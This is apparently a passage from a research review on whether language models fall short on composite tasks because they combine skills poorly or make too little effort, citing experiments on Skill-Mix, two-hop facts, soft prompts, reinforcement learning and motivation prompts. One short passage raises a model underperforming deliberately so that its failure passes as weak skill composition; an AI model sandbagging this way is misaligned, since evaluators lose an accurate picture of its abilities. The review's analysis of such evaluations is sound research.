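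Zhong and colleagues also tried to improve one capability at a time by adding written advice to the prompt. Advice about images raised Claude 3 Haiku's image score by 3.7 points and its score on images with reasoning by 4.6, although its reasoning score fell. Advice about reasoning raised the reasoning score, but the image score fell slightly and the score on images with reasoning dropped by 3.5 points. These results support their claim that the weaker capability limits performance on tasks that need both. They also show that a subtask score can rise without training, so it isn't a fixed measure of what a model can do.

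### Reading a picture and reasoning about it

Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, made a cleaner comparison. They turned text problems into images and asked models that accept images to solve them. They then split the same task into two calls, in which the model first copied out the text from the image and then solved the problem from its own copy. The two-call score is a kind of predicted score that needs no product rule, because the model's reading errors carry over into the second call.

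| Model | One call | Two calls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 Vicuna 13B | 18.9% | 41.1% | 22.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.4% | 74.5% | 19.1 |
| Molmo 72B | 75.4% | 80.9% | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 77.7% | 80.1% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 89.5% | 89.8% | 0.4 |

The prompts in both conditions included instructions to reason step by step, so a lack of written reasoning can't easily explain the gap. The models with small gaps had probably been trained on the combination. Molmo's training data included pictures of mathematics problems, and Qwen's included forms, invoices and tables. On a less familiar task, adding up playing cards under special rules, Molmo 7B scored 30% in one call and 44% in two calls.

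Two calls don't always give the highest score. Molmo 7B scored 59% at counting objects in a picture when it used one call and 25% when it used two. It was poor at the second step, counting words in a list, but could count objects directly, perhaps because its developers had trained it to. A predicted score can therefore be too low if the model has another way to do the task.

The researchers also tried a single prompt that named the two skills and gave their order. On one set of science questions, this raised LLaVA Vicuna's score from 29% to 65%, close to the 73% it scored with two calls. In sampled answers from two models, the models used the skills as instructed when given this prompt, but used a different strategy without it. Much of LLaVA's problem was probably a failure to identify which skills to use. Llama 3.2 hardly improved, averaging 48% without the prompt, 49% with it and 68% with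 two calls, so naming the skills isn't always enough.

Training Llama on pictures paired with its own solutions to the text versions also helped, but the gains generalized less than in the Skill-Mix experiment. Training on the card sums raised Llama's score on them from 11% to 72% and its score on a card-sorting task by about 16 points. Scores on the tasks without cards changed by only a few points. Ontalvilla and colleagues used the model's own solutions so that the training wouldn't also improve its reasoning, which makes the gains easier to attribute to composition. They tested only open models and only two skills at a time.

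### Neglect, lack of room or failure to combine

These tests make low effort a less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out. People needed seven minutes to write a four-skill text, which suggests that Skill-Mix involves a lot of searching, and a model could settle for the first text that fits most of the list. The Skill-Mix researchers describe leaving out a requested skill as a typical failure. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) reports that AI agents given written packages of instructions sometimes skipped prescribed steps even when told to follow them.

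In other failures, the model appeared to take a required skill into account but didn't fully demonstrate it. Some texts contained part of a logical argument but left out a premise, and others named a skill instead of showing it, though naming the skill could also be an easy way to get credit from a grader. Refusing credit for named skills lowered GPT-4's five-skill score from 36% to 24%.

Scores on pairs also depended on the type of skill. Before any extra training, Mistral 7B scored 86% on single literary and rhetorical skills and 85% on other single skills, but it scored 18% on pairs of literary and rhetorical skills and 48% on pairs of the others. If the model were only neglecting one skill in each pair, it's hard to see why it would do so much more often with literary and rhetorical skills. More likely, those skills are harder to combine.

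A third possibility is that models leave out skills to meet the length limit. An answer can have at most *k* − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence has to show two skills. An early version of the prompt asked models to shorten their first draft, and the second draft was sometimes worse because skills had disappeared. But the limit is tightest for two skills, which have to share one sentence, and looser for six, which get five. The length limit alone therefore shouldn't make the proportion of skills shown fall as *k* rises.

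Two further tests on the same skills and topic could distinguish the three explanations. In one, the model writes a separate sentence for each skill and doesn't have to connect them. In the other, it writes a connected text with a relaxed length limit.

| Cause of the missing skill | Separate sentences | Connected text with more room |
|---|---|---|
| The model neglects demands | Still missing | Still missing |
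| The demands compete for room | Present | Present |
| The model can't combine the skills | Present | Still missing |

The grader would need to require the longer text to work as one passage. Otherwise, the model could put unrelated sentences side by side without combining the skills. The grader would also need to record whether a skill was absent or attempted badly, because both currently score zero.

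A more basic control is to score each skill alone under the length limit of the combined task. Zhao and colleagues come close to this for pairs, since their single-skill test also allows only one sentence. After training on single skills, Llama could usually fit one skill into a sentence, but this doesn't show that one sentence is enough for two. Training on combinations, however, raised Llama's score on literary and rhetorical pairs from 17% to 51% under the same limit, so one sentence was enough for many of the pairs it had been failing.

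Even if composition explains most of the failures on Skill-Mix, the results may not carry over to agents. The prompt told the chatbots to write the text before the explanation, so, unlike the Blocksworld models, they could plan in writing only in their first draft.

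## Training experiments that isolate composition

Outside researchers don't know exactly what most commercial models were trained on. When such a model fails to combine two skills, it may have learned one of them badly, or only in the form used by the subtask test. Some researchers avoid this problem by training models themselves. They choose which facts or skills a model learns, check that it has learned them, and control which combinations appear in training.

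### A small network with known facts

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained an eight-layer network from scratch on facts about 2,000 made-up entities, each just a symbol. A fact links one entity to another through one of 200 relations, much as "capital" links Peru to Lima. The network learned 40,000 facts and also trained on 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers. Those questions used only 95% of the facts, and the network saw the other 5% only on their own.

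The table calls facts from the 95% practised and the rest isolated. All the test questions were new to the network.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Network with shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | about 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | about 0% | 84% |

(An appendix gives lower shared-layer scores for the two rows with an isolated first fact, about 80% and 60%.)

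The ordinary network failed whenever the second fact was isolated. For example, if "Peru's capital is Lima" were isolated, the network could name the capital of Peru but not the capital of the country where Machu Picchu is.

To find out why, the researchers looked at how the network represents the bridge entity, Peru in this example. By the fifth layer, the network's internal activity already indicates the bridge. Using a technique called patching, they replaced that activity with the activity for Peru from a different fact, such as one about Cusco, and checked whether the network still answered "Lima". Early in training, the replacement usually broke the answer. Replacements from practised facts began to preserve the answer at about the time the network learned to answer new questions made of practised facts. Replacements from isolated facts began to do so later, as the network learned to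 handle isolated first facts. So the network seems to have gradually come to represent each entity the same way, whichever fact led to it.

That explains why an isolated first fact does little harm. An isolated second fact does more harm because the wrong layers learn it. When the network answers a single-fact question, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers only convert the result into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the first answer, Peru, so the upper layers have to look up the capital. If that fact never appeared second in a practice question, the upper layers have never learned to look it up. The researchers tested this explanation by blocking the top three layers from reading the part of the question that carries the entity. Accuracy on single facts hardly changed, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero.

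They then tried two repairs. In the first, they trained the upper layers on the isolated facts, presented as internal activity instead of input symbols. This greatly improved performance on both failing tests without further two-hop training. In the second, they made the top four layers share parameters with the bottom four, so that whatever the lower layers learned about a fact was also available higher up. The signal still passed through eight layers, so extra computation can't explain the improvement.

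Low effort is an implausible explanation here, as it was for the trivia questions, because the network's success depends on where in the question the isolated fact appears. The result may also help explain why Balesni and colleagues found that Llama could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one but could not combine two invented facts. The real fact came second in their mixed questions, and Llama had probably seen it in many combinations before.

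The explanation applies less well to agents that write out their reasoning. Once a model has written "Peru", its lower layers can look up the capital as they would for a single-fact question.

### People who never appear in a combined fact

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* reports a similar experiment in ordinary English. The researchers invented 100,000 people and wrote biographies giving each person's birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Each person also had one friend and one enemy, which allowed two-hop questions such as when someone's friend was born.

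The researchers divided the people into two groups. For the exposed group, some versions of the training text included combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. For the held-out group, the text gave only single facts. Friends and enemies always belonged to the same group. After this training, they fine-tuned each network on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out people.

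The most useful results come from a small Llama-style network whose training text included combined facts in a structured format that didn't name the friend.

| People in the question | Single facts | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 98% | 77% |
| Held-out | 99% | 1% |

If the 99% applies to both facts in a question, the network should score about 98% on held-out people. It scored 1%, so it almost always failed to combine facts that it could recall.

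Other versions of the experiment give less clear evidence. A GPT-2 network trained on the same text recalled only 40% of single facts about held-out people, so its failure on two-hop questions was partly due to missing knowledge. The researchers think the combined facts had crowded out the biographies. When they trained GPT-2 without any combined facts, it recalled 93% of single facts about held-out people but answered only 1% of two-hop questions. Larger GPT-2 models, with up to 774 million parameters, did no better.

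The 77% for exposed people may not show much composition either, because the training text could have contained the answers. If it says when Zinedine's friend was born, the network can memorise that date without working out who the friend is. Two other results also suggest little composition. Text that gave the combined fact and also named the friend did not help on its own, and none of the networks could answer three-hop questions, even about exposed people. The researchers suspect that the networks learned associations for particular people instead of a general way to combine facts.

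The researchers conclude that people must appear in combined contexts during a model's first training before it can combine facts about them internally. The experiment supports this only when both facts are isolated, as in the last row of the first table, because each held-out person's friend was also held out. The symbolic network could handle an isolated first fact, so a network doesn't always need practice with both. The researchers also acknowledge that related facts often appear in the same document in large models' training data, which might serve as practice.

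### Skills that work alone but not together

Both experiments concern facts stored in a network. *When Skills Fail to Compose* tested operations instead, and supplied both the skills and their order so that the model did not need to plan.

The researchers trained each skill separately as a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned input vectors. A language model converts every token into a vector (a list of numbers) before its first layer, but the vectors in a soft prompt don't correspond to any words.

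Suppose the first skill moves the first digit to the end, the second swaps neighbouring digits, and the input is 26647378.

1. Moving the first digit to the end gives 66473782.
2. Splitting this into 66, 47, 37 and 82 and reversing each pair gives 66747328.

In the one-call test, the model gets both blocks and the original number, and must output 66747328 immediately. In the two-call test, it first outputs 66473782, then applies the other block to that number in a second call.

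| Model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 6.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 2.7% | 100% |

These are averages over 27 ordered pairs of skills. The 88.2% includes a training run in which one skill never worked properly; without that run, the average is 98.1%. The gap is about as wide as in the record-editing tests, where a single call reached at most 7.6%.

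The mistakes on digits don't look like skipped operations. A model that skipped one operation would output the result of the other, but only 10–16% of outputs matched either skill applied alone. The record-editing mistakes look more like omissions, since the first edit appeared in 60–72% of outputs and the second in only 10–30%. But the same models made the second edit reliably when it was requested in a separate call.

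The comparison between one call and two somewhat favors two calls, which give the model a written intermediate result and more computation, and took about 1.6 to 2.1 times as long to run. But one call can be enough for two operations. When the researchers paired a new skill with an operation from the model's training, such as reversing the digits, median accuracy in one call was 100% for all four models. Lack of computation therefore can't be the whole explanation.

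Part of the problem is where the blocks sit. Leaving an empty gap of 20 positions between a skill and its input disabled 63 of the 66 trained skills tested this way, and a second block also separates the first one from its input. The researchers retrained the skills to tolerate insertions. On the smallest model, every skill then scored 100% alone, but median accuracy on pairs was still 0.3%. For 25 of the 27 pairs on that model, the first skill usually still worked with a random block of the same length and scale but not with the trained partner. This difference was much less common on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and on Gemma, where the first skill often failed with the random block too.

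Training skills together solved the problem only for the blocks that were trained together. Accuracy on the pairs collapsed when the researchers replaced the partners with independently trained blocks for the same operations. So two blocks can both swap neighbouring digits almost perfectly, yet only one of them works with a given partner. A subtask score measures how well a block performs its own operation, so these two would score about the same.

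The researchers also repaired individual pairs by retraining one of the two blocks on combined examples. With only eight examples, this often destroyed the block's original skill. Median accuracy on that skill when tested alone fell to 23% or less unless the training also rehearsed it. Subtask scores measured before such training will therefore give the wrong predicted composite score for the retrained model.

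Soft prompts are an unusual way to give a model a skill, and ordinary instructions can work better. When the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model written instructions for editing records, it did about as well in one call as in two on 16 of the 18 pairs of edits that changed different fields. Soft prompts had failed on all 18. Written instructions helped less when both edits changed the same total, and one-call accuracy remained well below two-call accuracy on all six of those pairs. The results show that two skills that work well separately can interfere even when the model has nothing left to plan, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens in a chatbot that follows instructions in English.

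### Whether reinforcement learning teaches composition

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes rewarded kinds of attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this can teach a language model to compose skills or only makes it better at something it could already do. This matters here because reinforcement learning is also an obvious way to make a model more persistent.

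Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught Llama 3.1 8B 25 functions that change a string of characters, such as removing the vowels or reversing the order. Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess from the name what the function did. In the second stage, the model saw only names and inputs, and it could reason in writing before answering. The researchers trained it on some of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

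| Second stage of training | 2 functions | 3 functions | 4 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | under 3% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% | about 15% |

The model in the first row got about 90% of single functions right, so the product rule predicts 81% on pairs and 73% on sets of three. These predictions are probably somewhat high, because the model was trained on strings of 3 to 10 characters in the first stage and some functions produce much longer ones. One puts double brackets around every character, so the model has to apply the next function to 50 characters instead of 10. Still, longer strings seem unlikely to explain why the model scored almost zero on sets of three when the predicted score was 73%.

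Some of the ability also carried over to Countdown, a different task in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Reinforcement learning on strings raised accuracy on three-number problems from 17% to 35% when the training included pairs of functions, but only to about 20% when it used single functions. The model failed completely unless it had already learned the basic Countdown operations. These results are some evidence for a general ability to compose, whereas the soft prompts worked only with particular partners.

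Other studies also found that training on single skills isn't enough to teach models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but rarely solved problems that needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single skills may not prepare a model for combined tasks, but that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills.

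The main disagreement is whether a model needs to see worked examples of composition before reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped if the model had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. The paper describes this result as in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues.

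The difficulty of the training problems may explain much of the conflict. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which are easier than chains of three to five parts. They sampled 16 attempts per problem and discarded any problem on which every attempt failed. If a model succeeds on 15% of attempts, the chance that at least one of the 16 succeeds is about 93%. If it succeeds on one attempt in 1,000, the chance is under 2%, so almost all such problems are discarded and the model has very few successes to learn from.

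*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. Direct reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. With a warm-up on worked examples of composition, accuracy was about 40% before any reinforcement learning and about 50% after it. This approach used half as much training text as the direct method.

It's unclear whether reinforcement learning can extend composition to longer chains than the model has seen. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on writing short programs. A handful of worked examples was enough to teach composition, provided that no shortcut could solve them. Ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts failed to teach it. Reinforcement learning afterwards preserved the ability but didn't extend it to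 deeper combinations, which conflicts with the results of *Select and Improve* and of Yuan and colleagues. The tasks differ so much that it's hard to say which result is more typical.

Some of this work uses less artificial problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems into pairs in which the second required the answer to the first. After reinforcement learning on these pairs, four models with 4 to 30 billion parameters scored 69–80% on chains of three problems, compared with 40–70% after reinforcement learning on the original separate problems. The gain was 29 points for the model that had scored 40% and 10 points for the one that had scored 70%. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model went from almost no success to 60–70% on new combinations of coding skills. The researchers suggest that coding skills are easier to combine than mathematical ones because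 the model can merge pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning.

How hard a combination is to learn depends on its structure as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed a model as it learned Countdown. It learned to solve problems that split into two balanced halves before it learned long, lopsided ones, and it stayed weak on expressions whose right side is more deeply nested, such as 20 − (9 − (6 − 2)). An expression nested on the left, such as ((20 − 9) − 6) − 2, has the same number of operations and levels, so a general lack of effort wouldn't obviously make one harder than the other.

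### A new ability or a better habit

Yuan and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify how the models failed on chains of three functions. Before reinforcement learning on pairs, the models ignored the composition in more than half of the answers, for instance by working out one function and stopping. In an agent's log, this would look like a lack of effort. After the training, such answers disappeared, and most remaining mistakes were in applying a single function.

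A general increase in motivation doesn't explain the change, because reinforcement learning on single functions also rewarded the model for correct answers and hardly reduced these failures. But training on pairs may have taught the model the specific habit of continuing until it has applied every function. The same alternative explanation applies to the models that improved on Skill-Mix, which may have learned to cover everything on a list.

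Yuan and colleagues argue that training produced a new ability, partly because repeated attempts didn't help the original model catch up. On chains of five functions, the trained model led by 4 percentage points when each model had one attempt per problem, and by about 25 points when each had roughly 1,000. If the original model could already solve these problems but rarely did, one might expect it to succeed at least once in that many attempts.

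However, a tendency to stop early could produce the same result. Suppose a model can apply every function perfectly but, after each one, continues to the next only 10% of the time. It has to continue four times to finish a chain of five functions, so it finishes one attempt in 10,000. With 1,000 attempts per problem, it would solve only about 10% of the problems.

A prompt could help separate these possibilities by instructing the original model to evaluate the innermost function, write down the result, and continue outwards until no functions remain. If the model then solved most of the chains, it must already have been able to carry out the steps, and training had mainly taught it to follow them through. If it still mixed up the order or lost the intermediate strings, it probably lacked part of the ability to compose.

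## Experiments that change motivation and measure effort

If a model underperforms on a composite task because it makes too little effort, motivating it should close much of the shortfall by getting it to do more work. If it is already trying hard but can't combine its subskills, extra motivation should change little.

The test only works if the attempt to motivate the model succeeds. If adding "do your best" to the prompt doesn't change the score, effort may not have been the problem, or the words may not have changed the model's effort. Psychologists help distinguish these explanations with a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the intervention had its immediate effect. An experimenter could count how many times the model measures each block in a tower task, or how many reasoning tokens it uses for a written answer.

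| Effort | Score | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Low effort caused at least part of the shortfall |
| Rises | Doesn't rise | Effort wasn't the main limit, or the model spent the extra effort badly |
| Doesn't rise | Rises | The prompt changed something else, such as the model's method |
| Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise | None, because the prompt didn't work |

Even the first row is less clean than it looks, since a model that checks its work more may also join its subskills better.

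### Telling a model to try harder

Everitt and colleagues added one of two messages to Gemini 2.0 Flash's system prompt, either "Really go for it" or a statement that the model's answer didn't matter, so there was no point in bothering. On Information Gathering, the two-block tower task, the first message improved performance and the second reduced it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model scored far below the level predicted for full use of its capabilities.

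The improvement suggests that Gemini had been working at slightly below full effort. The rest of the shortfall could come from poor composition, or from low effort that a four-word message didn't correct. The size of the remaining shortfall is odd, because Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the two smallest shortfalls under the ordinary prompt. The average over three, four and five blocks may hide a larger shortfall at one of those sizes. A model with a big shortfall on every task would have been a better subject.

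The researchers don't report how many readings Gemini took under each message, so the experiment has no manipulation check. In their sample runs of Height Estimation, it took five readings after each message. Its estimate was off by 1.7% after the encouraging message and 4.5% after the discouraging one, but a typical error with five readings is about 4.5%, so the difference could easily be luck. Two runs are weak evidence about the average, but they do show that a model can read that nothing matters and still measure as usual.

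Encouragement could also change the predicted score. If "Really go for it" makes a model measure more accurately in Height Estimation too, its ordinary subtask score understated its ability, and the prediction was too low. An experimenter should therefore repeat the subtasks with each message. A gain on the subtasks would count against the assumption that models already make a full effort on short subtasks.

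### A tower that falls down

The same researchers tested persistence more directly with the Falling Tower task. A model has to stack 15 blocks, but when the tower reaches a preset height, the environment reports that the wind has knocked it down. The model can then stop or start over. In one sample run, a version of GPT-4 lost its tower at five blocks, wrote that building might not be feasible in such wind, and stopped. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at 11 blocks, wrote that it was determined to finish, and rebuilt it to the full 15.

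Poor composition is a weak explanation for stopping here. The model has just picked up and stacked blocks, and starting over requires no other skills. Stopping is also an explicit choice, so the experimenter doesn't have to infer it from a low score. GPT-4 had used only nine actions when it stopped, whereas a complete tower takes at least 28.

But a model may stop because it expects to fail again. GPT-4 was told that strong winds were making construction very difficult, and it gave the wind as its reason for stopping. Someone who wanted the tower very much might still decide that a second attempt was pointless. Telling the model that the wind had died down would help separate pessimism from a lack of persistence.

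The score is the average height achieved, which depends on stacking skill as well as persistence. Counting restarts would measure persistence more directly. The match with the goal-directedness ranking also rests on few models, since three of the eight in the main experiments were Gemini models, which didn't fit the pattern. The task gives reasonable evidence that some models give up when they could continue, but only weak evidence that giving up explains their shortfalls on other tasks.

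### Ten attempts to change motivation

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment. They gave five models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) 1,305 short tasks, such as writing a mystery story or a program to solve a quadratic equation. Before each task, the researchers added one of ten messages or none. Eight messages were meant to motivate the model, for example by promising $1,000 for success. The other two called the task meaningless or futile.

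The models rated their motivation from 1 to 100 and did the tasks in separate sessions. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 7 on each of seven qualities. The table shows averages over all five models.

| Message | Reported motivation | Answer length in tokens | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 541 | 5.41 |
| Competition | 84 | 534 | 5.39 |
| Purpose | 85 | 549 | 5.34 |
| Encouragement | 84 | 521 | 5.34 |
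| Guilt | 82 | 524 | 5.33 |
| Reward of money | 82 | 523 | 5.22 |
| Loss of money | 91 | 569 | 5.18 |
| Legacy | 79 | 412 | 5.15 |
| Punishment | 87 | 411 | 4.87 |
| Futility | 68 | 465 | 5.16 |
| Meaninglessness | 56 | 381 | 5.00 |

All eight motivating messages raised reported motivation, but none raised average performance. Nahum and colleagues rightly warn that averages hide differences between models, but performance rose significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of message and model. In that case, Gemini went from 5.46 to 5.53 after reading the competition message. By contrast, both demotivating messages significantly lowered performance in all five models.

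The threat of losing money comes closest to passing a manipulation check. It made answers longer in every model except Llama. Gemini's average rose from 761 to 845 tokens, but its performance fell from 5.46 to 5.35. This looks like the second row of the first table, in which effort rises and the score doesn't. However, the researchers cut answers off at 1,000 tokens, so many of Gemini's longer answers were probably incomplete, which would lower their grades. Truncation is less likely to explain why GPT-4o's performance fell from 5.77 to 5.64, because its answers averaged only 598 tokens, up from 512.

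The models' self-reports are a poor check of whether a manipulation changed their motivation. GPT-4o reported higher motivation (86 instead of 82) after reading that its effort would make no difference, but then performed worse. Under threat of punishment, Llama's reported motivation rose from 68 to 85, while its answers shrank from 527 to 303 tokens and its performance dropped from 5.28 to 3.75.

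Models tended to choose the task they had rated as more motivating, and their motivation ratings correlated with performance at 0.33–0.41, depending on how the researchers asked. But the ratings also correlated at 0.78 with the models' confidence in completing the task. Some of the tasks were physical ones that no chatbot can do. For those tasks, a low rating followed by poor performance doesn't show that low motivation caused the failure.

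The grader's effort ratings have a similar problem. They correlated at 0.81 with the ratings of task quality, so GPT-4o may have based its effort ratings partly on how good the answers were. Answer length is a cruder measure of effort, but it doesn't depend on the grader.

Nahum and colleagues suggest that some apparent limits on performance may reflect too little effort rather than too little ability. Their experiment can't test this for composite tasks, because they didn't score each task's parts separately and so had no predicted score for the whole task.

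### Why it is easier to make models worse

The demotivating messages show that effort affects performance, but not that the models normally hold back. Suppose a message reduces effort, and with it the score, by a tenth. A model that scores 58% will drop to about 52% whether its original shortfall came from low effort or from combining skills poorly. Only an experiment that increases effort can distinguish these two causes.

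The asymmetry may exist because the models already work near their full effort and have little room to improve. That would make composition a better explanation for any shortfall. But the motivating messages may also be bad at increasing effort. Six of the eight made answers shorter on average, so most of them failed the only independent check of whether they increased effort.

It is also unclear whether such messages change models' motivation or are just interpreted as requests for a particular style of answer. The futility message said there was no point in trying hard. A model trained to follow instructions could take that as a request for a brief, careless reply, and could likewise take "Really go for it" to mean "be thorough". In either case, the model may be fully directed toward what it thinks the user wants.

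The choice experiment makes it less likely that the messages change only style. When a message applied to only one of two tasks, models chose that task 81% of the time if the message promised money and 12.5% of the time if it described the task as futile. With no message, they chose it half the time. However, a user who offers $1,000 for one task is also strongly implying which one to pick.

A better test would measure where the extra effort goes. In the block tasks, a request for thoroughness might lead a model to take more readings of every block. A model that cared more about the height of the tower should mainly remeasure blocks that are close in height. It should also be more willing to rebuild a fallen tower, even though the message doesn't mention measuring or rebuilding.

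To be useful for diagnosing a shortfall, the message must increase effort without telling the model how to do the task, but it doesn't need to create anything like human motivation. "Measure each block five times" would be unsuitable because it supplies part of the method. If the score then rose, the model might have lacked effort before, or it might not have known that the tower required five readings of each block.

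Encouragement may also fail because a model is underperforming deliberately. Such a model could do well on each subtask but badly on the composite task, and an experimenter who saw that encouragement didn't help could mistake this for poor skill composition.

### Less thinking on harder puzzles

Researchers can also leave motivation alone and measure how effort changes as a task gets harder. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* with reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the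 number of moves.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning tokens. Near the size where their accuracy fell to about zero, they began to write fewer, although most were well below their token limits. The drop in tokens was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reader who favours the goal-directedness explanation might interpret this drop as models giving up when the work gets hard, but Shojaee and colleagues describe it as a limit on how well reasoning scales.

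Critics objected that the test itself caused some of the failures, in part because the answers are too long. If a move takes about ten tokens, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks need about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. A model that detects this has little incentive to keep reasoning. But accuracy started to fall at eight disks, where the answer takes only about 2,600 tokens, so length can't explain the first failures.

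The other objection is that some of the puzzles are impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. The study used a three-person boat for every size above three pairs, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for six pairs or more. A model that gives up early on an impossible puzzle is behaving sensibly, and its score of zero doesn't measure its ability. This objection doesn't cover the smaller sizes either. Claude failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, even though it almost always completed the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi.

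Small errors could also produce the collapse without any change in effort. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test in which models had to give only the first part of the solution to a ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy collapsed as the required part got longer, and the decline fitted a model of accumulating random errors. This doesn't fully explain the results of Shojaee and colleagues, because Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but got through more than 100 moves with ten, so its error rate per move must have depended on the size of the puzzle.

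The collapse also appears in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped sharply on larger ones, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning didn't reliably improve it. The researchers interpret abrupt drops as a sign of brittle reasoning because they would expect a real algorithm to degrade gradually. But the Hanoi figures above show that a constant error rate per move can produce a steep drop when each added disk doubles the number of moves. No one appears to have published a similar test of models released later in 2026.

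### Whether low effort causes the failure or follows from it

Suppose the objections don't apply, and a model does think less about a solvable puzzle that it then fails. It may have failed because it stopped too soon, or it may have stopped because it had no workable approach, in which case more thinking would not have helped. In either case, token use and accuracy would fall at about the same puzzle size, so a graph of them would not show which explanation is right.

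*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) removed knowledge of a well-known algorithm from models, then asked them to reinvent it. Without feedback from a program that checks solutions, the models made less effort after repeated failure. Their answers got shorter over successive rounds and contained fewer ideas, and some models stopped trying or blamed the testing environment. Because the models had been stripped of the knowledge they needed, missing ability probably came first and low effort followed.

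Even there, giving up may have made things worse. One small model had lost Dijkstra's algorithm, a method for finding shortest routes through a network. In its third round, it considered repeatedly picking the unvisited point with the shortest known distance, which is the core of the algorithm, but dismissed this as a method for a different problem. A little more persistence might have been enough to recover the algorithm, although the model may also have been unable to recognize what it had found.

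Models can fail even when they put in a lot of effort. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about people's beliefs, including their beliefs about other people's beliefs. Errors clustered in extremely long answers, most clearly on the hardest set of questions. The length may not have caused the errors, since harder questions may lead to both. But a researcher who equated failure with too little thinking would wrongly infer low effort in these cases.

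The most direct way to separate cause from effect is to keep the task fixed and make the model think more. Many reasoning models have a setting for this, so researchers don't have to rely on encouraging messages, whose effects are uncertain. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested four models on 125 interactive visual puzzles at every available setting. More thinking improved only some of the models, and too little thinking was probably part of their problem at lower settings. The others either lacked something that extra thinking couldn't supply or used the extra thinking badly.

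The researchers also compared ten models at the medium setting. The amount of thinking didn't explain which models did best, but how they divided it between puzzles seemed to matter. Stronger models thought much longer about hard puzzles than easy ones, while weaker models spent nearly the same amount on both. The weaker models may have failed to recognise which puzzles needed more work, which would be closer to a composition problem than a lack of effort.

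## Experiments that supply the steps

An experimenter can also do the composing for the model without trying to change its motivation. In the tower task, this could mean asking for each block's height in turn, then for the possible splits, and so on until the model only has to stack the blocks. If its score then rises to the predicted score, the model seems to have underperformed because it had trouble composing the steps.

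Supplied steps can also help in other ways, which weakens this inference. Asking for one thing at a time repeatedly prompts the model to work, shortens each answer, and may hide a weak subskill. How strongly a recovery supports the composition explanation therefore depends on which kind of help produced it.

### Four grades of help

The table runs from the least help to the most.

| Help | In the tower task | What the model no longer has to do |
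|---|---|---|
| Name the skills | Say that the task needs measuring, comparing splits and stacking | Recognise which subskills it needs |
| Give the plan | List the steps in order at the start | Work out the order and how the results connect |
| Set each subtask in turn | Ask for one block's height, wait, then ask for the next | Keep its place, decide when to move on, and keep working without a reminder |
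| Hand over correct results | State the true heights | Do the earlier subtasks at all |

Naming the skills a task needs helps a model only if it hadn't already recognised them. In the image tests by Ontalvilla and colleagues, naming the skills closed most of one model's gap on a set of science questions but barely changed another model's average.

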